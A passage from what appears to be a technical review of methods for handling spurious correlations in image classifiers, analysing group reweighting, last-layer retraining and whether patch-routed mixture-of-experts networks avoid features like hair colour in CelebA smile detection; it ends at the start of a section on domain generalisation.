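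2. Increase the weights of the groups with higher losses and reduce the others.
3. Update the network to lower the weighted loss.

Both methods normally need a group label for every training image. Both also become less effective when a network memorises its training images, because multiplying a loss of almost zero by 19 still gives almost zero. Stopping training early or penalising large network weights can help, because either can keep the training loss from falling that low.

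Just Train Twice doesn't need group labels for the training images. It trains one network in the ordinary way, assumes that the images this network misclassifies are mostly from minority groups, and trains a second network with extra weight on those images. It still needs group labels for model selection.

### Retraining only the last layer

An image network's backbone turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $h$, and the network's last layer, the head, computes a score for each class as $Wh + b$. When a network fails on a minority group, $h$ may not encode the core feature, or the head may give that feature too little weight.

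Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, a paper from 2022, argued that the head is often at fault. Their method, also known as deep feature reweighting or DFR, works as follows:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze the backbone.
3. Take images held out from training, with group labels, and select equally many from each group.
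4. Train a new head on those images.

In Roder and Schweighofer's experiments on Waterbirds, ordinary training scored 74.9% in the worst group, and retraining the head raised this to 90.7%. The backbone had evidently learned a great deal about the birds, even though the background matched the bird in 95% of its training images.

If a dense network already contains the core feature, a new architecture might improve worst-group accuracy just by changing how the last layer weighs the features. The new architecture should therefore be compared with a dense network whose head has been retrained, which takes only a few minutes. Retraining the head can't fix an architecture that drops the patch with the mouth, because the head can't recover information the backbone never passed on.

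A theorem by Park and colleagues shows that, under a simplified model of the backbone's output, worst-group error increases with how strongly images of the same class differ between backgrounds and how closely the head's weights align with that difference. The corresponding quantities for the core feature reduce the error. Retraining the head can change only the alignment. Changing the backbone could also reduce the difference itself, which would be an advantage for an architecture if someone demonstrated it.

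A model can score poorly after retraining even when its backbone already captures the information it needs. Yazdan Parast and colleagues classified car models using an ImageNet backbone that they hadn't trained on cars. DFR reached 32.75% accuracy, while their own method of training a linear head on the same frozen backbone reached 85.10%.

### What the corrections score

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, mostly for ResNet-50 networks, as reported in 2025 and 2026. Yazdan Parast and colleagues copied the results for the correction methods in their column from earlier papers, and Park and colleagues took theirs from a 2023 benchmark study.

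| Method | Group labels it needs | Waterbirds, Yazdan Parast and colleagues | Waterbirds, Roder and Schweighofer | Waterbirds, Park and colleagues | CelebA, Yazdan Parast and colleagues | CelebA, Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.6 | 74.9 | 69.1 | 30.6 | 62.6 |
| Resampling | Training images, if it balances groups and not just classes | – | – | 77.7 | – | 87.4 |
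| Group DRO | Training images | 91.4 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.0 |
| Just Train Twice | Validation images, for selection | 86.7 | – | – | 81.1 | – |
| Last-layer retraining | Held-out images, for training the head | 92.3 | 90.7 | – | 88.3 | – |

Group DRO's scores on Waterbirds range from 78.6% to 91.4%. One likely reason is that studies differ in how they choose which network to report. Roder and Schweighofer chose theirs by average validation accuracy, without group labels, while the comparison that reported 91.4% used group labels to choose.

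The two CelebA columns are also hard to compare. Yazdan Parast and colleagues describe a training set with equal numbers of blond and non-blond people. In that set, a classifier that called every woman blond and every man non-blond would be right 72% of the time, compared with 50% for one that always gave the same answer. Balancing the classes therefore made gender a more useful shortcut, which may partly explain why ordinary training scored only 30.6%.

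Ordinary training can also do better than the table suggests. *Mind the Tail* (Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues, 2026) reports 80.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for a ResNet-50 trained on all the images, which is higher than one of the Group DRO scores above. With a tenth of the data, worst-group accuracy was 52.3% when the images were selected at random and 68.6% when the selection method favoured images with rare visual content.

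A new architecture that reached 80% on Waterbirds would therefore be within the range of ordinary training. It would need about 90% on both benchmarks to match the best corrections. It could still be useful at a lower score if it needed no group labels, even for selection.

### When the minority groups are missing

All of these corrections rely on examples that break the correlation. In the two-feature example without a minority, the first step updates the core and spurious weights in proportion to 0.5 and 1.5. Every training example then has the same margin, so even with reweighting, the spurious weight stays three times the core weight however long training continues. A new minority example would have a margin of minus eight times the core weight, and more training would only make the classifier more confident in the wrong answer.

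Real networks fail in a similar way. When Roder and Schweighofer removed both minority groups from the Waterbirds training set, worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% to 27.6% for Group DRO and from 90.7% to 15.1% for last-layer retraining, both below the 33.4% of ordinary training. Each of the two remaining groups was identical to a class, so balancing the groups only balanced the classes. Retraining the last layer on images whose background always matches the class may also make it rely more on the background, although the experiment doesn't establish this.

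A few training images that weaken the correlation can be enough to help. In the medium one-to-one version of Spawrious, where 10% of each breed's training images share a common background, Group DRO scored 54.9% in the worst group, compared with 34.5% for ordinary training. In the medium many-to-many version, which has no shared background, Group DRO scored 47.3%, below ordinary training's 50.7%.

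Some methods work without minority groups, but they use information from elsewhere. Roder and Schweighofer's method creates the missing groups by cutting the birds out of their pictures, filling in the gaps and pasting the birds onto other backgrounds. It finds the birds with a second network trained on 287 images in which someone had marked the patches containing a bird. The method reached about 92% accuracy in the worst group.

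Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, change the backbone before any training on the biased data. They paste each object onto many random backgrounds and train the backbone to give nearly the same output for all of them. An ordinary linear head then trained on Waterbirds without minority groups scored above 90% in its worst group. The method needs cut-out objects, though as few as 50 gave close to the best results. For this test, the cut-outs came from the same bird collection as Waterbirds, so the backbone had already been trained on such birds. A control network trained on the same artificial images with ordinary class labels did worse, so the extra images don't account for the whole improvement.

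## Could a router that selects patches filter out a spurious feature?

If a router sent the experts only the patches showing the mouth and dropped those showing the hair, the experts would learn from the mouth alone, without group labels. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that their router selects the core feature, but their proof covers only data with no spurious feature. When one is added to their equations, the result depends mostly on how many patches it fills. The router can filter out a small spurious feature, but it can drop the core feature instead if the spurious one is large.

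### The patch-level design

The network cuts an image $x$ into $n$ patches, $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(n)}$, each of which is a list of numbers. It has $k$ experts, and each expert $s$ has its own router, which is just another list of numbers, $w_s$, of the same length as a patch. The router scores patch $j$ by the inner product

$$g_{j,s}(x) = \langle w_s, x^{(j)} \rangle,$$

which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The score is high when the patch resembles $w_s$. Expert $s$ receives the $l$ patches with the highest scores, and $J_s(x)$ denotes this selection.

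Each expert is a small two-layer convolutional network that applies the same neurons to every patch it receives. If $E_s(x^{(j)})$ is its response to one patch, the output of the whole network is

$$f(x) = \sum_{s=1}^{k} \frac{1}{l} \sum_{j \in J_s(x)} G_{j,s}(x)\, E_s(x^{(j)}),$$

where $G_{j,s}(x)$ is a weight called the gating value. A positive output means "smiling" and a negative one "not smiling". The dense network in the comparison is the special case with one expert that receives all $n$ patches with equal weight.

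Chowdhury and colleagues analyse two ways of training this network. In separate training, there are two experts. The routers learn first and then stay fixed while the experts learn, and every gating value is 1. The routers minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N_r}\sum_{i=1}^{N_r} y_i \Big\langle w_1 - w_2,\ \sum_{j=1}^{n} x_i^{(j)} \Big\rangle,$$

where $N_r$ is the number of images used to train them and $y_i$ is +1 or −1. This pulls $w_1$ towards the patches of smiling people and $w_2$ towards those of unsmiling people. In joint training, the routers and experts learn at the same time, and the gating values are a softmax over the selected patches,

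$$G_{j,s}(x) = \frac{e^{g_{j,s}(x)}}{\sum_{i \in J_s(x)} e^{g_{i,s}(x)}},$$

so they are positive and add up to 1.

### What the theorems prove

In the paper's data model, every image has exactly one core patch, which is the pattern $o_1$ if the label is +1 and $o_2$ if it is −1. The other $n-1$ patches are irrelevant patterns, equally common in both classes. These patterns can vary endlessly, and any that look more like $o_1$ than $o_2$ also score well with the first router. The number $l^*$ is one more than the largest number of such patches in any image, so $l^*$ places are enough to guarantee one for the core patch.

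Lemma 4.1 states that if $l \ge l^*$, the separately trained routers will, with high probability, send $o_1$ to expert 1 in every image with label +1 and $o_2$ to expert 2 in every image with label −1. The lemma does not guarantee that the expert receives only the core patch, since the remaining $l-1$ places go to the other patches with the highest scores.

The main theorems concern sample complexity, the number of training images needed to reach a given accuracy. For an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$, the sufficient numbers are of order

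$$\text{separately trained routers: } \frac{l^8 p^{12}\delta^6}{\varepsilon^{16}}, \qquad \text{dense network: } \frac{n^8 p^{12}\delta^6}{\varepsilon^{16}}.$$

Here $p$ is the number of families of irrelevant patterns, and $\delta$ gets smaller as the core patterns become easier to tell from each other and from the irrelevant ones. The two expressions are the same except that $l$ replaces $n$. With 16 patches and 2 per expert, their ratio is $8^8$, or about 17 million.

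That number shouldn't be taken literally, because both expressions are upper bounds on what training needs and the true requirements may be far smaller. Halving the error rate, for example, multiplies both bounds by 65,536. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that comparing two sufficient conditions isn't strictly rigorous, but argue that it's fair here because they derived both bounds by the same technique. The comparison is therefore reasonable evidence of the effect's direction, but not its size. They also tested the networks on artificial images made of 16 handwritten digits. A single 0 or 1 determined each image's label, and the other 15 digits were from 2 to 9. The patch-routed network reached 95% accuracy with 60% of the training images that the dense network needed.

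For joint training, the bound is of order $k^4 l^6$ and the other factors are the same, but the theorem assumes that, from some point in training onwards, each class has an expert that receives the core patch of every image in the class and gives it the largest gating value. Chowdhury and colleagues leave the proof of this assumption to future work because the routers' behaviour in joint training is hard to track. In the digit experiment, 300 training images were enough for the assumption to hold in 95% of the images of one class and 92% of the other. However, the digits from 2 to 9 stood for irrelevant patterns, so the experiment doesn't test whether the router would select a core patch over a spurious one.

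### Why the irrelevant patches drop out

In separate training, each step moves $w_1$ in the direction of the average of $y$ times the sum of the patches. If the classes are equally common, that average is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j x^{(j)} \,\Big|\, y=+1\Big] - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j x^{(j)} \,\Big|\, y=-1\Big].$$

The grey backdrop adds the same amount to both terms, so it cancels. Only the core patterns remain, and the direction is

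$$\tfrac12\,(o_1 - o_2).$$

The second router moves in the opposite direction. After enough steps, the random starting values and sampling noise hardly matter, and $w_1$ points roughly along $o_1 - o_2$. The pattern $o_1$ then gets a high score, while a patch that resembles neither core pattern scores about zero.

The irrelevant patterns cancel only because they are equally common in both classes. Whether a pattern determines the label or merely accompanies it makes no difference. Black hair in the smile detector is more common in one class, so it wouldn't cancel. Lemma 4.1 doesn't cover this case because the data model excludes such features.

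### Adding a spurious feature

Chowdhury and colleagues don't work out this case, so the calculation below extends their model to it, which is easy to do from their gradient.

Let $s_+$ be a patch of black hair and $s_-$ a patch of blond hair. Each image has $c$ patches of one or the other, and the hair matches the label with probability $r$, so that smiling people have black hair and unsmiling people blond hair in a share $r$ of the images. Assume that all the patterns have length 1 and are orthogonal, meaning that the inner product of any two different ones is zero. The hair patches in a smiling image then add up to $c\,(r s_+ + (1-r)s_-)$ on average, and those in an unsmiling image to $c\,((1-r)s_+ + r s_-)$. Half the difference joins the core term, and the router moves in the direction

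$$\tfrac12\,(o_1 - o_2) + \tfrac12\,c\,(2r-1)(s_+ - s_-).$$

If $r = 0.5$, the hair is irrelevant and the second term vanishes, as in the original proof. Otherwise, the second term remains. The table gives the first router's scores for a smiling person with black hair, up to a common factor that grows with training.

| Hair patches, $c$ | Match with label, $r$ | Score of the mouth | Score of each hair patch | Expert 1 receives, if $l=1$ | Expert 1 receives, if $l=2$ |
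|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.5 | 0.45 | Mouth | Mouth and hair |
| 2 | 70% | 0.5 | 0.4 | Mouth | Mouth and hair |
| 2 | 95% | 0.5 | 0.9 | Hair | Hair only |
| 4 | 95% | 0.5 | 1.8 | Hair | Hair only |

The first row supports the idea of filtering, at least when $l=1$. Expert 1 receives the mouth of every smiling person and never their black hair. The second router still selects the blond hair of smiling people, because they have no unsmiling mouth to outscore it. But expert 2 receives blond hair only from smiling people, so the hair it receives is no longer correlated with the wrong label. The router has removed the harmful correlation without group labels. The lead of 0.5 over 0.45 is narrow, though, and the benefit disappears at $l=2$.

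With two hair patches and a 95% match, the router does the opposite of what the researchers want. Each hair patch scores 0.9, and with $l=2$ they take both places and crowd out the mouth. In general, hair outscores the mouth when

$$c\,(2r-1) > 1.$$

This requires a match above 75% for two patches but only above 60% for five. In a portrait cut into 16 patches, hair will often cover more of them than the mouth.

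Assuming that the two core patterns are orthogonal also favors the router. Smiling and unsmiling mouths look much more alike than black and blond hair do. If the inner product of the two mouth patterns were 0.5, the mouth's score would fall to 0.25, and even a single hair patch would score higher.

Changing $l$ can't solve this. Once hair scores higher than the mouth, any $l$ large enough to include the mouth also includes all the hair. Longer training can't solve it either. In the previous section's two-feature example, the minority examples gradually gained influence because the loss on the majority shrank. But the loss for separately trained routers is linear, so every image keeps the same influence throughout training and the ratio between the two scores never changes. Balancing the groups before training the router would work, since it sets $r$ to 0.5, but it requires the group labels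 that the router was supposed to make unnecessary.

Worst-group accuracy doesn't necessarily fall sharply when other patches displace the mouth. With $c = l = 2$ and $r = 0.95$, the experts receive the following patches.

| Person | Expert 1 receives | Expert 2 receives |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling, black hair | Two patches of black hair | Two irrelevant patches |
| Smiling, blond hair | Smiling mouth, one irrelevant patch | Two patches of blond hair |
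| Not smiling, black hair | Two patches of black hair | Unsmiling mouth, one irrelevant patch |
| Not smiling, blond hair | Two irrelevant patches | Two patches of blond hair |

The mouth reaches an expert only in the minority groups, where it's needed. Suppose that each hair patch adds $a$ to the evidence for the class it usually accompanies, and each mouth patch adds $b$ to the evidence for its own class. The evidence for the correct label is then $2a$ in the majority groups and $b - 2a$ in the minority groups. The network can classify every group correctly, but only if $a > 0$ and $b > 2a$. A dense network receives every patch, so its evidence is $b + 2a$ and $b - 2a$ respectively, and it can set $a$ to zero and ignore the hair.

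The routed network therefore has to rely on hair for 95% of the images and can learn about mouths only from the other 5%. At the start of training, this makes the learning signal for using the mouth about 20 times weaker than in the dense network. If the training set had no minority groups, the mouth would never reach an expert during training.

All of this applies only to separately trained routers. The smile detector from the same paper used joint training, so the calculation doesn't predict its results. It also routed patches of a feature map produced by earlier convolutional layers, rather than patches of the photograph. Chowdhury and colleagues note that their analysis extends to such a network as long as the input to the routed layer satisfies the data model. That condition may be hard to meet, because convolutional layers mix information from neighbouring areas. A patch centred on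 the mouth could then carry information about the hair too, and selecting patches would no longer separate the two features.

### When the router and the experts learn together

In joint training, a router's updates depend on what its expert has already learned. Differentiating the formula for the network's output shows how. For one image, and ignoring changes in which patches are selected, the update to $w_s$ is proportional to

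$$y\,v \sum_{j \in J_s(x)} G_{j,s}\,\big(E_s(x^{(j)}) - \bar{E}_s\big)\, x^{(j)},$$

where $\bar{E}_s$ is the average of the expert's responses, weighted by the gating values, and $v$ is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the prediction is worse. The router raises the score of patches that contribute more than average to the correct answer and lowers the score of those that contribute less.

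Suppose an expert receives the mouth and one patch of hair from a smiling person with black hair, with gating values of 0.5 each. The expert responds with 0.1 to the mouth and 0.3 to the hair, so the average is 0.2. The update then moves the router towards the hair by $0.05v$ and away from the mouth by $0.05v$, although both patches supported the correct answer. If the smiling person had blond hair and the expert responded to it with −0.3, the update would instead move the router towards the mouth by $0.1v$. Early in training, when $v$ is similar for all images, the majority images outweigh the minority ones by about ten to one.

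Unlike the linear loss of separate training, this loss lets the minority catch up, because $v$ shrinks on images that the network already classifies confidently. But a patch outside the top $l$ contributes nothing to the update, so once the mouth has dropped out of the top $l$ in an image, training on that image does nothing to bring it back.

Liao and Kyrillidis (2025), in *Guided by the Experts*, prove something similar for soft gating, where every expert processes every input. They train a "student" mixture of experts to imitate a fixed "teacher" mixture of the same form. Let $a$ be the alignment between a student expert and its counterpart in the teacher, where 1 is a perfect match, and let $b$ be the same for their routers. Near the start of training, the two grow approximately as

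$$\frac{da}{dt} \propto a^2, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} \propto a^3.$$

Both rates depend on the expert's alignment, not the router's. When $a$ is 0.1, the two expressions equal 0.01 and 0.001, so the router barely changes until its expert has made progress. Once the expert has learned a substantial part of its feature, the router learns quickly.

The squared term also turns a small early lead into a large one. With a constant of 1, an expert that starts at an alignment of 0.02 reaches 0.5 at time 48, while a second expert that starts at 0.016 has reached only about 0.07. Liao and Kyrillidis show that the experts match their counterparts one after another in this way, in an order set by their random starting values.

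The paper's inputs are random numbers, not images, and none of its features are spurious, because everything the teacher uses determines the output. Applying its findings to the smile detector is therefore an inference. If the router learns from what the experts have already learned, it will tend to favour whichever feature they learn first. If that feature is hair colour, the router will learn to select patches of hair. If the experts had first learned about mouths, from data in which hair colour and smiling were uncorrelated, the router might learn to select the mouth instead.

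A router may also learn a different feature from the one its experts need. *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning* (2022) analyses data in which each input carries one signal for its cluster and another for its label, and proves that the router learns the cluster signal. This is useful when each cluster needs its own rule. But if the clusters were hair colours, one expert would receive the people with black hair and another the people with blond hair. Each expert would then see only one hair colour, so it couldn't use hair colour to tell its images apart. However, 95% of the first expert's images would show smiling people, so it could reach 95% accuracy by always answering "smiling". This too is an inference, since the paper's clusters are not spurious features.

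### Noise that is unrelated to the label

Several researchers have argued that sparse routing makes networks more robust in general. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (Sun, Nittala and Burkholz, 2026) compares a dense linear model with a routed one that has the same total number of parameters. In each example, only one of several blocks of features carries a signal, but random noise affects all the features. The dense model has to apply the same weights to every example, so it picks up noise from the blocks that carry no signal, while the routed model uses only the block that does.

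Their formulas give an expected squared error of 0.67 for the dense model and 0.50 for the routed one when there are two equally common blocks of one feature each, the true weight is 1, and signal and noise each have variance 1.

Sun and colleagues draw the noise in this model independently of the signal, and the label depends only on the clean signal, so the noise is an irrelevant feature, like the grey backdrop. Their largest image test also added random noise to ImageNet photographs regardless of class. At the highest noise level, a V-MoE scored 59.65% and a dense Vision Transformer 46.57%, although the two were almost equal on clean images. The V-MoE used images of 384 pixels a side and the dense model used 224, so routing may not explain the whole difference. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, by contrast, the type of corruption predicts the class.

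The theory also assumes a nearly perfect router. Sun and colleagues justify this assumption with a theorem about a router trained on examples labelled with the correct block. The smile detector's router had no such labels showing which patches mattered.

Their treatment of routing errors is more relevant to spurious features. They consider an input that belongs to one block but also contains a signal from another that is strong enough to make the router choose the wrong expert. A dense model, they note, may do better in some of these cases. In the two-block example above, if the intruding signal is twice its normal size, a direct calculation gives an expected squared error of 2.25 for the routed model and 1.11 for the dense one. The routed model does worse because it discards the correct block entirely, while the dense model still uses it. By analogy, if hair colour determined which expert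 processed an image, a misleading hair colour could do more damage in a routed network than in a dense one.

Sparse routing can also make it easier to recover the separate rules behind a set of data. In *When Does Sparse Routing Help?*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) assume that a mixture of $k$ experts generated the data, and bound the error in estimating each expert's function. When all the experts are active, the bound contains the factor $\Delta^{-(2k-2)}$, where $\Delta$ measures how different the two most similar experts are. When only $K$ experts are active for each input, the factor becomes $\Delta^{-(2K-2)}$ in the regions that the bound covers. With eight experts and $\Delta = 0.5$, activating two instead of all eight reduces the factor from 16,384 to 4. With one active expert, the factor disappears from the bound for the function that the router selects.

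These are again upper bounds, and Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether they are the best possible. The bounds also describe how well a model recovers the process that generated the training data, assuming conditions don't change afterwards. If one of the rules in that process used hair colour to predict smiling, a more accurate estimate would presumably reproduce that rule more closely.

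## What did the CelebA and CIFAR-10 experiments with patch routing find?

The proof for patch-level routing doesn't cover spurious features, so the claim that it can avoid them depends on one smile-detection experiment. The routed network was more accurate than the dense one when hair colour was correlated with smiling. But it was also more accurate without that correlation, so its advantage may be unrelated to how much it relied on hair colour.

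### The smile detector

Chowdhury and colleagues started with a 10-layer wide residual network, a convolutional network with few layers but many filters in each. They replaced its last convolutional layer with a patch-routing layer that had the same number of parameters. The new layer has eight experts, each with a router that selects 2 of the 16 patches in the feature map from the earlier layers. They trained the routers and experts jointly. They compared this network with the original dense version and averaged the results over five runs.

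The first experiment had no added correlation. The networks learned to classify CelebA faces as smiling or not smiling, and the routed network reached 86% accuracy with less than a fifth of the training images that the dense one needed. This result agrees with the direction of the paper's theorems.

The second experiment added the 95% link between hair colour and smiling to the training set, and both networks were less accurate than in the first. The routed network was still the more accurate of the two and still needed fewer images to reach a given accuracy. Chowdhury and colleagues plot these results as curves and don't state the size of either drop in the text.

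They explain the lower accuracy by saying that the models may have learned hair colour instead of smiling. Yet they write in the abstract that the experiments show patch-level routing "can avoid learning spurious correlations". It's hard to see how both can be right, because if the routed network had avoided the correlation, adding it should have lowered accuracy only slightly. The experiment supports the weaker claim that the routed network was the more accurate of the two under this correlation.

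### Why a lead doesn't imply less reliance on hair

Suppose that a network judges a share $h$ of the test photographs by the hair and the rest by the mouth. When it uses the mouth, it is right with probability $a$. If the test set is balanced, so that hair colour says nothing about smiling, the hair gives the right answer half the time, and the average accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}h + (1-h)\,a.$$

If the training data lacks the correlation, we assume the network always uses the mouth, so its accuracy is $a$. The table compares a hypothetical dense network with two hypothetical routed ones. Both routed networks are more accurate than the dense network when they use the mouth, but neither relies less on hair.

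| | Dense | Routed A | Routed B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of photographs judged by hair, $h$ | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Accuracy after training without the correlation, $a$ | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Average accuracy after training with it | 68% | 74% | 70% |
| Drop in percentage points | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Accuracy in the majority groups | 88% | 94% | 95% |
| Accuracy in the minority groups | 48% | 54% | 45% |

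Under the correlation, Routed A is six points more accurate than the dense network, although it relies on hair exactly as much. Routed B relies on hair more than the dense network and does worse in the minority groups, but its average accuracy is still two points higher. Either would match the result Chowdhury and colleagues describe, in which the dense and routed networks both lose accuracy but the routed one stays ahead.

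The drop is therefore a better comparison than the lead, because it accounts for how good each network was to begin with. But the drop equals $h(a - \tfrac{1}{2})$, so for the same reliance $h$, a network that starts with higher accuracy drops more. This is why Routed A drops more than the dense network. Dividing each drop by the network's original margin over guessing corrects for this. The results are 12/30, 16/40 and 20/40, or 40%, 40% and 50%, which are the values of $h$ in the first row.

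This correction works only if the test set is balanced and the correlation doesn't change how well the network reads mouths. Group accuracies would measure $h$ more directly, because in this simple model the difference in accuracy between the majority and minority groups is $h$, whatever $a$ is.

Giving the dense network more images until the two networks are equally accurate without the correlation, and then comparing them with the correlation present, would also favour the dense network. If it trained on 5,000 images and the routed network on 1,000, it would see 250 minority images and the routed network would see 50. The number of minority images strongly affects whether a network memorises them or learns the core feature.

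### What the experiment leaves open

Chowdhury and colleagues report the smile detector's overall test accuracy, not its accuracy in each group, and their description of the experiment doesn't give the mix of hair colours in the test set. If the test set had the same 95% link as the training set, the three invented networks would score 86%, 92% and 92.5%, all higher than their scores without the correlation. The real networks' accuracy fell, so the link in their test set was probably much weaker.

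The test set may have been the ordinary CelebA one, which includes many faces with brown, grey or no hair. A rule based on black and blond hair gives no clear answer for those faces. If so, average accuracy would be a poor measure of how much either network used such a rule.

Some of the drop might not be due to the correlation. At most 5% of each class in the biased training set had a hair colour other than the usual one for that class, so people with brown or grey hair must have been rare. A network might do worse on brown-haired people just because it had seen so few of them. Comparing the biased set with a control set of the same size, containing only black-haired and blond people with half of each group smiling, would isolate the effect of the correlation.

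Gender was probably a second spurious feature, because nearly all the blond people in CelebA are women. If about half of the black-haired people are men, and the researchers chose photographs by hair colour without regard to gender, about 85% of the men in the biased training set would be smiling. A beard or lipstick would therefore help predict the label, and both are on or next to the mouth. A router that dropped every patch of hair from the head but kept the mouth would still pass on these gender cues.

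It's also unclear how many patches the routers dropped. Each image has 16 patches, and the eight experts take two each, so there is room for all of them. If no two routers selected the same patch, the whole image would reach the experts, including all the hair. The layer drops patches only when routers select the same ones. If all eight selected the same two, it would drop the other 14.

A shortcut connection may also have carried information around the routed layer. In a standard wide residual network, the last convolution is inside a block that adds its input to the output of its convolutions. Replacing only the last convolution would leave this shortcut connection in place, so information about the hair could reach the final answer even if no router selected it.

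Chowdhury and colleagues don't show a map of the selected patches on test faces for the CelebA experiment, which would help with the question of overlap. The most useful comparison would be between smiling people with black hair and smiling people with blond hair. If the routers selected the mouth in both groups and rarely selected the hair, the filtering explanation would be much more convincing. The researchers could also change the hair colour in the photographs and count how often the classifier's answer changed, to find out whether the bypass mattered.

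No one appears to have independently replicated the CelebA result, though a replication could easily be part of a paper about something else. Scopus, a database of academic publications, lists 22 citations of the paper. The lead author's later papers in ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning research, are about removing experts or storing them with less memory. *FairSMOE* also uses sparse experts on CelebA, but to make a classifier fairer across several attributes at once, so it doesn't repeat the smile test.

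### CIFAR-10 objects on random backgrounds

Chowdhury and colleagues also ran three experiments on CIFAR-10. They used the ordinary images in the first, pasted the images onto randomly chosen pictures of plants in the second, and placed vehicles among randomly chosen animals in the third. The routed layer had four experts, each taking 16 of 64 patches, so it again had as many places as patches and didn't have to leave any out.

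They count these results as further support for their theory that routing reduces the number of training images a network needs. The added backgrounds are a sensible test of that theory because they fill the picture with material the network should ignore. The animals are probably harder to ignore, since an animal is an object with a definite shape and not just a texture behind the vehicle.

But the backgrounds were random, so they were irrelevant features, like the grey backdrop in the smile detector. Success on these images fits the proof that irrelevant patches cancel out of the router's update, but it doesn't show how the router treats features that predict the label.

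A small change would turn the plant experiment into a test of spurious correlation. The researchers could put ferns behind 95% of the trucks and cactuses behind 95% of the ships, and then swap the plants at test time. The calculation for separately trained routers suggests that this would be much harder. Suppose that the vehicle covers 16 of the 64 patches and the plant covers the other 48, and let $r$ be the share of images with the usual plant for their class. If all the patches of one kind look alike, and the patterns are otherwise unrelated, the plant patches score higher than the vehicle patches when

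$$48\,(2r-1) > 16,$$

that is, when $r$ is above about 67%. At 50%, as with random backgrounds, the plants score zero. At 95%, each plant patch would score 2.7 times as much as a vehicle patch, and the 16 places would all go to plants. Chowdhury and colleagues used joint training for their wide residual networks, so the real threshold could be quite different.

### Does sparse routing improve accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10?

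If routing made networks much more accurate in general, they might also do better on minority groups without relying less on the spurious feature. Two studies from 2026 suggest that the improvement on ordinary CIFAR-10 is small or depends heavily on the rest of the network. Both use routers that send the whole image to one or two experts, so they don't test patch selection.

Rokah, Veress and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision*, used a ResNet-18 to turn each image into 512 numbers, which they fed to one of three classifier heads. The dense head had a single hidden layer of 512 units. The other two had eight experts of 64 units each, so all three heads had about the same number of parameters. One of these two used soft gating, and the other selected the top two experts for each image.

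| Head | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100% | 87.86% |
| Soft gating, all eight experts | 100% | 88.24% |
| Sparse routing, two of eight experts | 100% | 88.16% |

The gains over the dense head are 0.38 and 0.30 percentage points. Even with 10,000 validation images, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.3 points, and Rokah and colleagues don't report how much the results vary across repeated runs, so the three heads may well be equally good. Sparse routing also did no better than soft gating, so these figures give no evidence that leaving experts out improves accuracy.

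All three networks classified every training image correctly, so sparse routing evidently didn't prevent a fit close enough for a network to memorise its minority images.

Sun, Harn and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparse MoE Help in Vision?*, asked what share of a network's arithmetic must take place in the routed part before sparse routing helps. If the experts do only 5% of the arithmetic, routing can improve little. The researchers varied this share by changing the size of the experts and by using two kinds of backbone, a standard one and a "depthwise" one, whose convolutions need less arithmetic and so leave a larger share to the experts. Each image went to one of eight experts.

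| Backbone | Routed share of compute | Dense accuracy | Routed accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.5% | 84.34% | 82.16% | −2.18 |
| Depthwise | 18.0% | 76.75% | 75.48% | −1.27 |
| Standard | 19.7% | 83.51% | 83.24% | −0.27 |
| Depthwise | 48.8% | 76.25% | 78.16% | +1.90 |
| Standard | 54.7% | 83.04% | 84.11% | +1.07 |
| Depthwise | 83.3% | 75.90% | 80.69% | +4.79 |

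In these six configurations, routing hurt accuracy when it covered less than a fifth of the compute and helped when it covered about half or more. The gain was smaller at 54.7% than at 48.8%, although Sun and colleagues describe it as rising steadily with the routed share. The loss in the first row and the gain in the last are clear, but with only five runs per configuration, the middle four differences can't be distinguished from zero by the usual 5% standard.

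The gain of 4.79 points is less impressive beside the other results in the table, because it raised a weak dense network from 75.90% to 80.69%, which is below all three standard dense networks. The most accurate network in the table is also dense. Larger experts have more parameters, so the experiment changes expert capacity along with the routed share, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. They also tuned their settings on CIFAR-10's test images and warn that this may make their CIFAR-10 results optimistic.

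Routing a large share of the compute didn't always improve accuracy. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 with experts in its later layers routed about 38% of its compute. Selecting two experts per image raised accuracy by 1.17 points over the dense network, but the sparser option of selecting one lowered it by 2.08 points.

Sun and colleagues also tried expert choice, the routing used in the smile detector, and it scored 1.2 points below the dense network on CIFAR-10. This is weak evidence about the smile detector, because their experts each select images from a batch, while the smile detector's experts each select patches from one image. An expert that skips an image loses the whole object, but one that skips a patch may lose only some background.

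Both studies found that experts specialise by class. In Rokah and colleagues' networks, most experts handled mainly one or two classes, while one or two others contributed to many. Sun and colleagues found that experts specialised more sharply on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. In one of their narrower networks, most test images went to one to three of the eight experts, although all eight had been active in training.

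Both studies used CIFAR-10 without an added spurious feature, so their results don't show whether an expert for trucks has learned what a truck is. The router may have responded to the truck itself or to something that came with it, such as a road. Corrupted CIFAR-10, where each class has its own type of image corruption, illustrates the problem. If 98% of the trucks were blurred and blur were rare in other classes, a router that responded only to blur would send nearly all the trucks to the same expert. A chart of experts against classes would look almost the same as for a router that responded to the trucks themselves. Only the first router would send a blurred frog to the truck expert.

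## Do mixtures of experts cope better when the kind of image changes?

A router that recognises trucks by their blur may send a sharp truck to the wrong expert. Domain generalisation tests can expose mistakes like this. Researchers train a network on some kinds of images, called domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and test it on another, such as sketches. A vision transformer with sparse experts does somewhat better on these tests than the same transformer without them, but it's much harder to tell whether that's because it relies less on spurious features.

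### Why a new domain is an indirect test

Most of the results below come from five datasets in DomainBed, a standard collection of benchmarks.

| Dataset | Domains | Classes | Images |
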